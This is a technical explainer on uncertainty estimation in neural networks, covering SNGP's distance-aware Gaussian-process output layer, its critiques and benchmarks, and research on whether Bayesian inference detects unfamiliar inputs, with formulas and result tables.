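Averaging several networks' predictions lowers confidence only where they disagree, and separately trained networks can all be confidently wrong about the same unfamiliar input. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) traces this failure to the output layer. An ordinary output layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the last hidden features, so confidence depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between the classes, not on how far it lies from the training data.

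Suppose each input is a single number, with class A between −2 and −1 and class B between 1 and 2. A network learns the logit $3x$ for class B, which puts the boundary at 0. At 1.5, in the middle of class B, its confidence is 0.99. At 10, where there are no training data, the logit is 30 and the confidence is within one trillionth of 1. A second network might learn $4x$, but it would also be nearly certain at 10, as would the average of the two. The labels fix the boundary fairly well but provide no evidence about an input at 10.

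Liu and colleagues found the same behaviour in deep networks trained on two-dimensional points. They placed a third cluster of points, absent from training, far from the two known classes. Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout were uncertain only near the boundary between the two classes and made confident predictions for the third cluster. A Gaussian process that took the coordinates directly as inputs became uncertain in every direction away from the data.

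### The safest prediction far from the data

Liu and colleagues use a worst-case argument to decide what a classifier should predict where it has no evidence. The training data constrain the true label probabilities on familiar inputs, but on unfamiliar inputs those probabilities could be anything. The cautious choice there is the minimax prediction, which is the one whose worst possible score is best.

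Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a prediction $p$ scores $\sum_j p_j^2 + 1 - 2p_k$ when the true class is $k$. The worst case is when the true class is the one with the lowest predicted probability. A uniform prediction over $K$ classes scores $1 - 1/K$ whatever the label. Any other prediction has a larger sum of squares and gives at least one class less than $1/K$, so its worst-case score is higher. For three classes, the uniform prediction always scores 0.67, while (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) scores 0.015 if the first class is right and 1.715 if it is wrong. The uniform prediction also has the best worst-case score under the log score.

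If $\pi(x)$ is the probability that an input comes from the familiar domain, the best overall prediction is a mixture:

$$p(y \mid x) = \pi(x)\, p_{\text{familiar}}(y \mid x) + \big(1 - \pi(x)\big)\frac{1}{K}$$

If a network with three classes gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, and the image has a 70% chance of being familiar, the network should report a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.73 for "cat".

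The mixture requires a way to judge how familiar an input is, and Liu and colleagues propose using distance. They call a model distance-aware if some measure of its uncertainty rises with the average distance between an input and the training data. They describe this as a necessary condition for good uncertainty estimates, but that follows only if the chosen distance tracks familiarity. The average is also a poor summary. If half the training inputs are at −5 and half are at 5, the point 0 has the same average distance as the training inputs, even though there is no data there.

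The worst-case assumption is deliberately harsh. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, an extended version of the work, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) concede that a non-uniform prediction is sensible when an unknown class resembles a known one, as a pickup truck resembles a truck. A uniform prediction is also not sensible under distribution shift if the classifier can still recognise the input.

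### Keeping distances through the hidden layers

Gaussian processes have the desired behaviour when the covariance between two function values depends on the distance between their inputs. The usual choice is the radial basis function, $k(x, x') = \exp(-\|x - x'\|^2/2)$. After a single noise-free observation, the variance at distance $d$ is $1 - e^{-d^2}$, which is 0 at the observation, 0.63 at distance 1 and 0.98 at distance 2.

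On raw images, however, such a process generalises poorly. SNGP therefore lets a neural network extract features $h(x)$ and puts the Gaussian process on top of them. The process can then respond only to distances between features, so those distances need to reflect distances between inputs. Liu and colleagues aim for a two-sided bound:

$$L_1\, d(x, x') \;\le\; \|h(x) - h(x')\| \;\le\; L_2\, d(x, x')$$

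The upper limit stops small changes to an input from causing large changes in its features. The lower limit stops the network from mapping different inputs to the same features, a failure called feature collapse.

Residual layers, which output $x + g(x)$ for an input $x$, make the bound attainable. If $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor $\alpha < 1$, the layer multiplies any distance by between $1 - \alpha$ and $1 + \alpha$. Over $n$ layers, the limits become $(1-\alpha)^n$ and $(1+\alpha)^n$. These limits are loose in a deep network. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and 12 layers, a distance could shrink to 0.0002 of its original size or grow 130-fold.

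Spectral normalisation controls $\alpha$. The largest singular value $\lambda$ of a weight matrix $W$ is the most that multiplication by $W$ can stretch any vector. After each training step, the algorithm estimates $\lambda$ and rescales the matrix if it exceeds a chosen limit $c$:

$$W \leftarrow \frac{c}{\lambda}\, W \quad \text{if } \lambda > c$$

The proof of the lower bound needs the limit $c$ to be below 1. In practice, Liu and colleagues tune $c$ on validation data, because a tight limit pushes each layer towards copying its input and hurts accuracy. The 2022 paper says that preserving distance strictly is impossible in any case, since networks compress images into far fewer numbers.

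van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, point to further gaps. SNGP leaves batch normalisation unconstrained, and in ordinary trained networks they found that these rescaling layers could stretch distances up to about twelvefold. Downsampling, which shrinks an image between layers, breaks the two-sided bound altogether. Their own method constrains batch normalisation as well, but with $c = 3$, too high for the proof to apply. The two-sided bound is therefore a design goal that working networks only approximate.

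### A Gaussian process as the output layer

An exact Gaussian process on $N$ training examples requires the inversion of an $N \times N$ matrix, and the work grows with $N^3$. SNGP avoids this with random Fourier features. It passes the hidden features through a layer of cosines with random, untrained weights:

$$\phi(x) = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{D}}\; \cos\big(R\,h(x) + b\big)$$

The entries of $R$ come from a standard normal distribution and those of $b$ from a uniform distribution between 0 and $2\pi$. Liu and colleagues used $D = 1{,}024$ cosines. The product $\phi(x)^\top \phi(x')$ approximates the radial basis function of the distance between $h(x)$ and $h(x')$, multiplied by an amplitude $\sigma^2$. The logit for class $k$ is $\phi(x)^\top \beta_k$, so the only trainable weights in the output layer are the vectors $\beta_k$.

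Ordinary gradient descent trains these weights together with the hidden layers. In the last pass through the data, the algorithm also accumulates what it needs for a Laplace approximation, a Gaussian posterior centred on the trained $\beta_k$. With a standard normal prior, its covariance is

$$\Sigma_k = \Big(I + \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_{ik}(1 - p_{ik})\, \phi_i \phi_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

where $\phi_i$ is the feature vector of training example $i$ and $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the network gives it for class $k$. (New examples add terms to the same sum, which is what makes output-layer updates possible.) For a new input, the variance of the logit is

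$$v_k(x) = \phi(x)^\top \Sigma_k\, \phi(x)$$

Each training example reduces the variance for inputs with similar features. An input unlike any training example keeps nearly the full prior variance, about $\sigma^2$, and its mean logit moves towards 0. Ambiguous examples have the most influence because each example is weighted by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99. One training example on the decision boundary therefore reduces the variance as much as about 25 similar examples that the network classifies with 99% confidence.

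SNGP uses a fixed number of random features, which span a fixed number of directions. Enough data will reduce the variance in all of these directions, including those that matter for inputs far from any training example. Van Amersfoort and colleagues showed this on a one-dimensional problem with a gap in the data. SNGP was very uncertain in the gap after 1,000 examples, but after a million it was as certain there as on the data. Their alternative, deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), summarises the training set with a small number of learned "inducing points" and stayed uncertain in the gap at both dataset sizes.

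In reply, Liu and colleagues showed a similar one-dimensional problem on which random features followed the exact process closely, apart from small ripples, while a version with inducing points did not return to its prior away from the data. In their preliminary experiments, a better approximation of the covariance function brought no meaningful improvement. The dependence on dataset size remains despite these results, because the number of features is finite.

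### From a variance to a probability

With two classes, the predicted probability is the average of the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, over a Gaussian logit with mean $m$ and variance $v$. This average has no exact formula, but a simple expression known as the mean-field approximation comes close:

$$p \approx \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v / 8}}\right)$$

The probit approximation replaces the sigmoid with the cumulative curve of a normal distribution, which has nearly the same shape and whose average over a Gaussian has an exact formula. A mean logit of 4 gives a probability of 0.98 at variance 0, 0.91 at variance 5 and 0.79 at variance 20. As the variance grows, the probability approaches 0.5 but never crosses it, so the predicted class stays the same.

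The amplitude $\sigma^2$ limits how far this correction can go. A variance of 20 requires an amplitude of about 20 or more. With an amplitude of 1, a mean logit of 4 still gives a confidence of at least 0.97, and only a smaller mean logit could lower it further. In the 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues choose the amplitude that minimises NLL on a small set of held-out familiar data. They compare its effect to dividing every logit by a single tuned number, a standard way to recalibrate an ordinary network, and report that the amplitude hardly affects OOD detection. Some of SNGP's calibration advantage may therefore come from this tuning and not from distance.

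With more than two classes, SNGP can divide the logits in the same way before applying the softmax. Or it can draw logits from the Gaussian and average their softmax outputs, which needs no further passes through the network. Liu and colleagues found that the two options performed similarly.

Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, propose to drop the softmax. They apply the two-class formula to each class separately and divide by the total:

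$$p_k \approx \frac{\text{sigmoid}\big(m_k / \sqrt{1 + \pi v_k/8}\big)}{\sum_j \text{sigmoid}\big(m_j / \sqrt{1 + \pi v_j/8}\big)}$$

For three classes with mean logits of 2, −2 and −2, the first class has a probability of 0.79 at variance 0 and 0.49 at variance 20. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of classes, whereas sampling must first factorise a covariance matrix between classes, which takes computation that grows with the cube of that number. On ResNet-50, a mid-sized image network, 1,000 samples added about 7% to prediction time, so avoiding sampling matters most for small models or very many classes.

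The formula did not reduce quality. For a sigmoid network with a Laplace approximation on ImageNet, its ECE was 0.010, against 0.015 with 1,000 samples. Sampling approximates the true average more closely, so the formula's lower ECE probably reflects errors that happen to offset each other. Across SNGP and two other methods, the new outputs matched or beat softmax on NLL and had a lower ECE on ImageNet. However, the networks also used a different training loss, which Mucsányi and colleagues found helped even without a Gaussian. Their formula also ignores correlations between classes.

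### The founding experiments

Liu and colleagues tested SNGP on a large image network (Wide ResNet-28-10) with ten random seeds. They compared it with dropout with ten passes, an ensemble of ten networks, and a version that had the Gaussian-process layer but no spectral normalisation. These are the 2022 results, which use the highest class probability as the OOD score. "Other CIFAR" means CIFAR-100 images for networks trained on CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-10 images for networks trained on CIFAR-100.

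| Trained on | Method | Accuracy | ECE | ECE, corrupted images | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, other CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Single network | 95.8% | 0.028 | 0.153 | 0.946 | 0.893 |
| CIFAR-10 | Monte Carlo dropout | 95.7% | 0.013 | 0.099 | 0.934 | 0.903 |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep ensemble | 96.4% | 0.011 | 0.092 | 0.947 | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian-process layer only | 95.8% | 0.017 | 0.100 | 0.964 | 0.902 |
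| CIFAR-10 | SNGP | 95.7% | 0.017 | 0.099 | 0.960 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-100 | Single network | 80.4% | 0.107 | 0.258 | 0.799 | 0.795 |
| CIFAR-100 | Monte Carlo dropout | 80.2% | 0.031 | 0.136 | 0.800 | 0.797 |
| CIFAR-100 | Deep ensemble | 82.5% | 0.041 | 0.146 | 0.812 | 0.814 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian-process layer only | 80.3% | 0.034 | 0.059 | 0.835 | 0.797 |
| CIFAR-100 | SNGP | 80.3% | 0.030 | 0.060 | 0.846 | 0.798 |

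SNGP was about as accurate as a single network and much better calibrated. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, its ECE was less than half that of the ensemble. It was also better than the ensemble at detecting house numbers, which look unlike the training photographs. The ensemble was better at detecting photographs of other objects, and it was more accurate throughout. In the 2020 experiments, SNGP took 6.3 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 3.9 for a single network and 38.1 for the ensemble.

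The choice of score affects this comparison. In 2020 Liu and colleagues used a score based on the size of the logits before softmax, and with it SNGP beat the ensemble on both kinds of unfamiliar image. Their results are measured as area under the precision–recall curve, so they are not directly comparable with the AUROC values above.

The third task was to recognise what a user wants from a chatbot. The CLINC dataset has 150 known types of request, with 150 training sentences for each. It also has 1,500 requests that fit none of these types. The network was BERT, a pretrained language model.

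| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 96.5% | 0.024 | 0.897 | 10 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96.1% | 0.021 | 0.938 | 86 ms |
| Deep ensemble | 97.5% | 0.013 | 0.964 | 84 ms |
| Gaussian-process layer only | 95.9% | 0.075 | 0.941 | 19 ms |
| SNGP | 96.6% | 0.014 | 0.969 | 17 ms |

Here SNGP was nearly as well calibrated as the ensemble and slightly better at detection, and it took about a fifth of the time. The ECE covers known and unknown requests together, so it measures something different from the ECE for the images.

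van Amersfoort and colleagues had a rival method to promote, but their results are a useful check from another group. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar, their SNGP had an AUROC of 0.940, against 0.932 for a standard network, a difference close to the margin of error. An ensemble of five reached 0.967 and DUE reached 0.958. SNGP's lead over ensembles on house numbers thus disappeared in another group's hands.

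### How much does the distance constraint contribute?

Without the constraint, a network can discard any information that does not help to separate the known classes. It may then give a teapot the same features as a cat, and a Gaussian process that takes only these features as input will assign high confidence to the label "cat".

van Amersfoort and colleagues show that one way of training can even encourage this. Earlier combinations of networks and Gaussian processes learned their features by maximising a quantity that includes a penalty on the logarithm of the determinant of the covariance matrix. For two examples with covariance $k$, the determinant is $1 - k^2$, which falls to 0 as their features merge. SNGP trains with an ordinary classification loss and does not have this penalty, although its features can still collapse for the first reason.

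Their measurements show large improvements with the constraint but do not isolate the effect of spectral normalisation. On SVHN, the AUROC of one earlier method rose from 0.498, no better than guessing, to 0.959, and that of another rose from 0.876 to 0.958. However, the constrained versions also used a different network, a Wide ResNet, while the unconstrained ones used VGG-19, which lacks residual connections.

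Liu and colleagues' tables isolate the effect of spectral normalisation, and on images it is close to nil. With the same network and output layer, adding spectral normalisation changed the AUROC on SVHN from 0.964 to 0.960 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.835 to 0.846 for CIFAR-100. In their 2020 experiments it reduced the ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 0.175 to 0.090, but in 2022 the same comparison gave 0.100 without it and 0.099 with it. Most of SNGP's measured benefit on images therefore comes from the output layer. On CLINC, spectral normalisation clearly helped, reducing the ECE from 0.075 to 0.014 and raising the AUROC from 0.941 to 0.969.

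### Distance in pixels and distance in meaning

A photograph shifted by a few pixels has the same content as the original, but can be further from it in pixel distance than a photograph of a different object against the same background. Spectral normalisation limits how much a network can stretch Euclidean distance, which *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) says is not meaningful for images. The paper gives this as the likely reason why a stronger distance constraint did not reliably improve uncertainty estimates in its tests.

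Liu and colleagues reply that a bound on pixel distance still implies a bound on distance in meaning if the two distances differ by a limited factor. This is correct, but the implied bound can be so loose that it guarantees almost nothing. If features preserve pixel distance to within a factor of 10 either way, and meaning differs from pixel distance by up to a factor of 50 either way, features preserve distance in meaning only to within a factor of 500.

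Their more practical answer is to use data augmentation to teach the network which changes to its input matter. AugMix, a method that trains on altered copies of each image, reduced SNGP's ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 0.099 to 0.026 and raised its AUROC on SVHN from 0.960 to 0.976. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the corrupted test images resemble the altered training copies, so the improvement in ECE may not extend to other kinds of shift.

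### Reliability under shift

Postels and colleagues compared six methods that estimate uncertainty from a single pass through one network, and concluded that most are poorly calibrated under distribution shift. They define calibration as how well uncertainty separates right predictions from wrong ones, because most of these methods do not output probabilities, which ECE requires. They measure this separation with AUROC, the chance that a random wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a random right one. Two of their tests used corrupted CIFAR images. Two others required classifying every pixel of a street scene, using either corrupted photographs (Cityscapes-C) or simulated changes in light and weather (CARLA-C). Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) also constrains distances but scores an input by how common its hidden features are in the training data.

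| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Cityscapes-C | CARLA-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

Postels and colleagues describe SNGP as the only single-pass method that consistently beat an ordinary network's entropy. In their results, it did so on three of the four tests and tied on CARLA-C. SNGP did worse than the ensemble on all four, though only slightly on the street scenes.

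SNGP may have done better than DDU because its prediction combines the mean logit, which reflects distance from the decision boundary, with the variance, which reflects distance from the training data. Unusual features indicate that an input is unfamiliar, but they are a poor guide to whether the answer is wrong. For example, a network may classify an odd-looking car correctly and a typical-looking but ambiguous animal incorrectly. The criticism therefore applies mainly to methods that use feature distance or density alone.

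### What one network leaves out

SNGP's posterior covers only the output weights, so no posterior sample can recover a feature that the fixed hidden layers have discarded. Separately trained networks may learn different features, and Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that the strongest uncertainty estimates come from full ensembles whose members reach separate solutions. The ensemble's lead on the other CIFAR images fits this view, since distinguishing similar-looking objects may depend on features that a single network lacks.

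Liu and colleagues accept the point and treat the two approaches as complementary. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of SNGP networks had an ECE of 0.042 on corrupted images, compared with 0.092 for an ordinary ensemble, and an AUROC of 0.920 on CIFAR-100 images, compared with 0.914. On ImageNet, the SNGP ensemble was more accurate than a single SNGP network (78.1% against 76.1%), but its ECE was higher (0.039 against 0.013). Averaging lowers confidence, so an ensemble of well-calibrated networks can be underconfident. The combination also requires training and running several networks, which SNGP was meant to avoid.

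## The case that Bayesian inference does not detect the unfamiliar

Henning and colleagues doubt that Bayesian inference by itself raises uncertainty away from the training data, because Bayes' rule only reweights functions by how well they predict the training labels. Whether the functions that fit well disagree elsewhere depends on which functions had high prior probability. If inference alone did raise uncertainty away from the data, nobody would need to build distance awareness into a network.

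Their limiting example has only two possible functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input. Suppose $h(x) = g(x) + 1$, the labels come from $g$, and the label noise has standard deviation 1. Each observation then typically multiplies the odds in favour of $g$ by about 1.65, so after 20 observations the odds are around 22,000 to 1. Almost all of the posterior is now on $g$, so the disagreement has nearly vanished at every input, however far from the data. Uncertainty is therefore equally low on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, even though the inference is exact.

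A neural network can represent far more than two functions, but this does not guarantee disagreement, because the prior must also give enough weight to functions whose predictions differ. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, point out that out-of-distribution (OOD) benchmarks therefore cannot rank approximations by how close they are to the posterior. If the posterior itself detects OOD inputs poorly, a closer approximation could get a worse score.

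### Removing the approximation error

When a practical Bayesian network detects unfamiliar inputs poorly, the cause could always be its approximation to exact inference. D'Angelo and Henning therefore studied very wide networks, for which exact inference is possible, and very small ones, for which close-to-exact sampling is feasible.

In a wide network, the input to each unit is a sum of many contributions with independent random weights. If the prior variance of the weights shrinks in proportion to the width, the central limit theorem makes this sum Gaussian as the width goes to infinity. The prior over functions then becomes a Gaussian process, with a covariance function (or kernel) $k$ that depends on the architecture. For regression with Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$, the posterior variance at a new input $x_*$ has an exact formula:

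$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^\top (K + s^2 I)^{-1} k_*$$

Here $K$ contains the covariances between training inputs, and $k_*$ contains those between $x_*$ and the training inputs. The first term is the prior variance, and the second is how much the training data reduce it. The labels do not appear in the formula, so for a given kernel the uncertainty is the same whether the model fits them well or badly.

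For small networks, D'Angelo and Henning used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the simulation of a sliding particle introduced earlier. The particle's position is the current setting of the weights. The algorithm gives the particle a random push and uses the gradient of the log posterior density to follow its motion in many small "leapfrog" steps. It then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for the error of taking finite steps. Repeating this move produces a chain of samples. D'Angelo and Henning ran five chains of 5,000 moves, with 50 leapfrog steps per move.

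The main dataset had 20 points in a plane, from two clusters centred at (−2, −2) and (2, 2). With a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, uncertainty was low on the clusters and high elsewhere. With the kernel of a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), uncertainty followed the data much less closely, although the predictions fitted the labels well. Another dataset had 50 points on two concentric rings. The RBF kernel gave high uncertainty in the empty centre and in the gap between the rings, but the ReLU kernel did not. HMC on finite networks gave similar patterns to infinite-width networks, even at moderate widths, so approximation error does not explain the failure on these problems.

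### Why an RBF kernel behaves differently

With an RBF kernel, every input starts with the same prior variance, and each training example reduces the variance only nearby. D'Angelo and Henning compare this to kernel density estimation, which estimates how common inputs are in a region by placing a small bump on every training input and summing the bumps. The posterior variance is roughly a constant minus such an estimate, so it is higher where training inputs are rarer, as OOD detection requires.

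For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and $d$ inputs, the kernel is

$$k(x, x') = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2\pi}\sqrt{q(x,x)\,q(x',x')}\,\big(\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta\big)$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ set the prior variances of weights and biases, $q(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, x^\top x'/d$, and $\cos\theta = q(x,x')/\sqrt{q(x,x)\,q(x',x')}$. This covariance depends on the size of the inputs and the angle between them, and it does not fall steadily with distance. The prior variance grows with the square of the input's length, so some regions start out with much less uncertainty than others.

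For example, suppose that both variances are 1 and that there is one noise-free observation at the centre of each cluster. At the midpoint, (0, 0), where there are no data, an RBF process with a length-scale of 1 keeps 99.9% of its prior variance, while the ReLU process keeps 23%.

Other architectures avoid the problem. A network with cosine units has a kernel close to the RBF kernel, and SNGP's output layer also makes use of this. In the cluster experiment, the cosine network's uncertainty looked much like that of the RBF kernel. The sceptical conclusion is therefore that good detection depends on the architecture and prior, and that Bayes' rule alone is not enough.

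### From points in a plane to images

D'Angelo and Henning repeated the exact calculation on handwritten digits. They divided the ten digits into five pairs, trained on 1,000 images of one pair with labels of −1 and 1, and used either the other digits or images of clothing as unfamiliar inputs. These are averages over the five pairs, with posterior standard deviation as the score:

| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
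|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, length-scale 1 | 99.4% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, length-scale 5 | 99.5% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| RBF, length-scale 10 | 99.4% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 98.9% | 0.884 | 0.995 |
| Cosine, $\sigma_w^2 = 100$ | 99.0% | 0.895 | 0.973 |

The RBF kernel no longer has an advantage. The differences between kernels on other digits are small compared with the variation between pairs, and the ReLU kernel beat every RBF version on clothing. D'Angelo and Henning explain that some unfamiliar images are closer in pixel distance to the training images than some test images are. The model is therefore uncertain about test images when the length-scale is short, and confident about unfamiliar images when it is long.

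These results also complicate the sceptical case, because a kernel that supposedly lacks the right properties achieved an excellent AUROC of 0.995. Brightness may be part of the explanation. The ReLU kernel's prior variance grows with the magnitude of the input, and pictures of clothing have more bright pixels than digits do. Detection based on brightness would fail on dark unfamiliar images. D'Angelo and Henning found that, in two-dimensional slices through the space of images, the points of lowest uncertainty barely looked like digits. They suggest a general test of whether samples from a detector's regions of low uncertainty resemble the training data, as they should if the detector is good.

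### Sampling the posterior of larger networks

The HMC study by Izmailov and colleagues comes closest to exact inference in a modern image classifier. On CIFAR-10, the average of their samples had better accuracy and likelihood than an ensemble of 50 networks. It was also slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images, with an AUROC of 0.881 on house numbers and 0.857 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.853 on both for the ensemble. Better inference helped a little, which is consistent with the sceptical view but does not follow from it. A specialised detector based on distances between hidden features reached 0.991 on the house numbers.

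By contrast, HMC was the least robust method in the study under distribution shift, which was tested with corrupted CIFAR-10 images. At high corruption intensities, even a single ordinary network did better.

These samples may not represent the whole posterior. Izmailov and colleagues compared the variation between independent chains with the variation within each one. About 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 passed the usual threshold for agreement, but some individual weights failed badly. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) re-analysed the same samples on corrupted images and found that accuracy differed between chains by up to 8%, noticeably more than it varied within a chain. The three chains apparently explored different regions, so the results under shift depend partly on where each chain went.

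The most dramatic result against HMC is open to a similar doubt. In *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Sheinkman and Wade (2025) trained small networks on 370 points from the middle of a wavy one-dimensional curve and tested them on 130 points from either side. HMC's coverage, the share of test points that fall inside the model's 95% interval, dropped almost to zero. Mean-field variational inference, a cruder method that fits a separate Gaussian to each weight, did better with ReLU units. Sheinkman and Wade point out that HMC's intervals were already too narrow on familiar inputs, and that its chains could have failed to explore the posterior. Combining ten runs from different starting points hardly helped. The experiment shows that a computationally demanding sampler can produce overconfident predictions outside its training data, but it doesn't show that the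 exact posterior would do the same.

### How averaging can fail under distribution shift

On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, the HMC average was 44% accurate and a single ordinary network was 69% accurate, although HMC was more than five percentage points better on clean images. This weakness on corrupted images has a clearer explanation. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, trace it to weights that the training data leave undetermined.

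In images of handwritten digits, many pixels near the border are always black, with a value of zero. A first-layer weight attached to such a pixel is always multiplied by zero, so it has no effect on the likelihood. If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, its posterior is identical to its prior:

$$p(w_{\text{border}} \mid \mathcal{D}) = p(w_{\text{border}})$$

Every posterior sample therefore contains a random value for that weight. This has no effect while the pixel stays black. But suppose that 100 such weights have a prior standard deviation of 1, and that a corruption raises each border pixel to 0.5. Together, the weights then add a random number with a standard deviation of 0.5 × √100 = 5 to the input of each first-layer unit.

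In a neural network, these contributions do not cancel in the average, as they would in a model that is linear in its weights, because they pass through non-linear units first. Ordinary training avoids the problem because weight decay pushes unused weights to zero. Without weight decay, they would stay at their random starting values.

Always-black pixels are a special case of a linear dependency. If two pixels $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every training image, their joint contribution to a unit is

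$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2)(x_1 + x_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 - w_2)(x_1 - x_2)$$

The last term is zero throughout training, so the data provide no information about $w_1 - w_2$, which keeps its prior spread. Noise that makes the two pixels unequal makes the term nonzero. Convolutional networks share weights across positions, so border pixels matter less, but similar dependencies within small patches of the image have the same effect.

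Measurements support this account. Along directions in which the digit images hardly vary, the sampled weights had almost exactly their prior spread, while ordinary training had set them close to zero. Noise along those directions harmed the Bayesian average's predictions but not the ordinary network's. In one test with fog or extra brightness, a Bayesian network with a heavy-tailed prior did no better than guessing, while an ensemble remained above 90% accurate. Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout approximate Bayesian inference more crudely, but they avoid this problem because each ensemble member is an ordinary trained network and dropout stays close to one.

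In this failure, the network gives wrong answers on inputs that still have a correct one. This does not show that the posterior misses unfamiliar inputs. The random weights on newly active pixels can ruin accuracy, but they also make the sampled networks disagree, which can help a detector flag those inputs as unfamiliar.

### Confidence far from the data

ReLU networks have a further problem at large distances. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and is linear (plus a constant) within each. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, consider an input $x$ multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$. Eventually $\alpha x$ enters a region that extends to infinity and never leaves it. From there on, the log of the ratio between the probabilities of classes $k$ and $j$ is

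$$\log\frac{p_k}{p_j} = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)^\top x + (a_k - a_j)$$

where the vectors $v$ and constants $a$ are fixed for that region. Unless two classes have identical vectors there, one class wins by a margin that grows without limit, and its probability approaches 1 in almost every direction. Dividing all the logits by a constant only delays this. A network of radial basis functions has the opposite behaviour, because its logits fade to zero and its prediction becomes uniform. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded.

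Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, reply that a Gaussian posterior over the last layer's weights is enough to stop confidence from reaching 1. They use the same correction as SNGP, which divides the mean logit by $\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}$, where $v$ is the logit's variance. Far from the data, the last hidden features grow in proportion to $\alpha$. The mean logit and the square root then grow at the same rate, so their ratio settles at a constant. For two classes, the limiting confidence is at most

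$$\text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the posterior, and $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance, the variance in the direction that the posterior pins down most tightly.

The guaranteed limit is below 1 but can be very close to it. With $\|\mu\| = 2$, a smallest eigenvalue of 4 gives a maximum confidence of 0.83, and one of 0.1 gives 0.99996. More data usually shrink this eigenvalue, which weakens the guarantee. The bound also applies only at extreme distances, so it guarantees nothing about a photograph of a new kind of object.

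In experiments with two CIFAR-10 classes and noise images multiplied by 100, the method reduced average confidence on the noise from 98.9% to 50.6%. It also reduced average confidence on familiar images from 96% to 76%, so the network may have become underconfident. Kristiadi and colleagues had chosen the prior variance partly by its effect on noise images, so the method had some access to unfamiliar data. The theorem does not cover more than two classes, where results varied. On far-away noise, the last-layer method detected every image for a ten-class CIFAR-10 network, but for a handwritten-digit network its confidence stayed at 99.9% and its AUROC was 0.096, far worse than guessing.

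A follow-up paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), attributes the remaining confidence to the network's finite number of ReLU features. These make the variance of the output grow with the square of the distance, which only keeps the ratio of the output's mean to its standard deviation constant. The paper adds a Gaussian process that represents infinitely many further ReLU features and whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. The ratio then shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, and the prediction becomes uniform in the limit, with any number of classes. The added process has almost no variance near the training data, so it barely changes predictions there. For the same reason, its basic form does little to reduce confidence on unfamiliar inputs close to the data.

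### Whether a better prior would help

A Bayesian can answer all of this by blaming the prior. The posterior is the correct conclusion from the prior and the data, so if it is confident in the wrong places, the prior ruled out the wrong functions. D'Angelo and Henning largely agree. They fitted the same network to the same one-dimensional data with two priors, one whose variance shrank as the layer got wider and one whose variance did not. The network fitted the data well with either prior, but its uncertainty away from the data differed greatly between the two.

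Choosing a prior is difficult because performance on familiar data provides little guidance. In the HMC study, Izmailov and colleagues tried three families of prior on film reviews and got accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9%. Varying the scale of a Gaussian prior over a wide range also made little difference. Priors that perform about equally well on a test set may still lead to different predictions on data unlike it.

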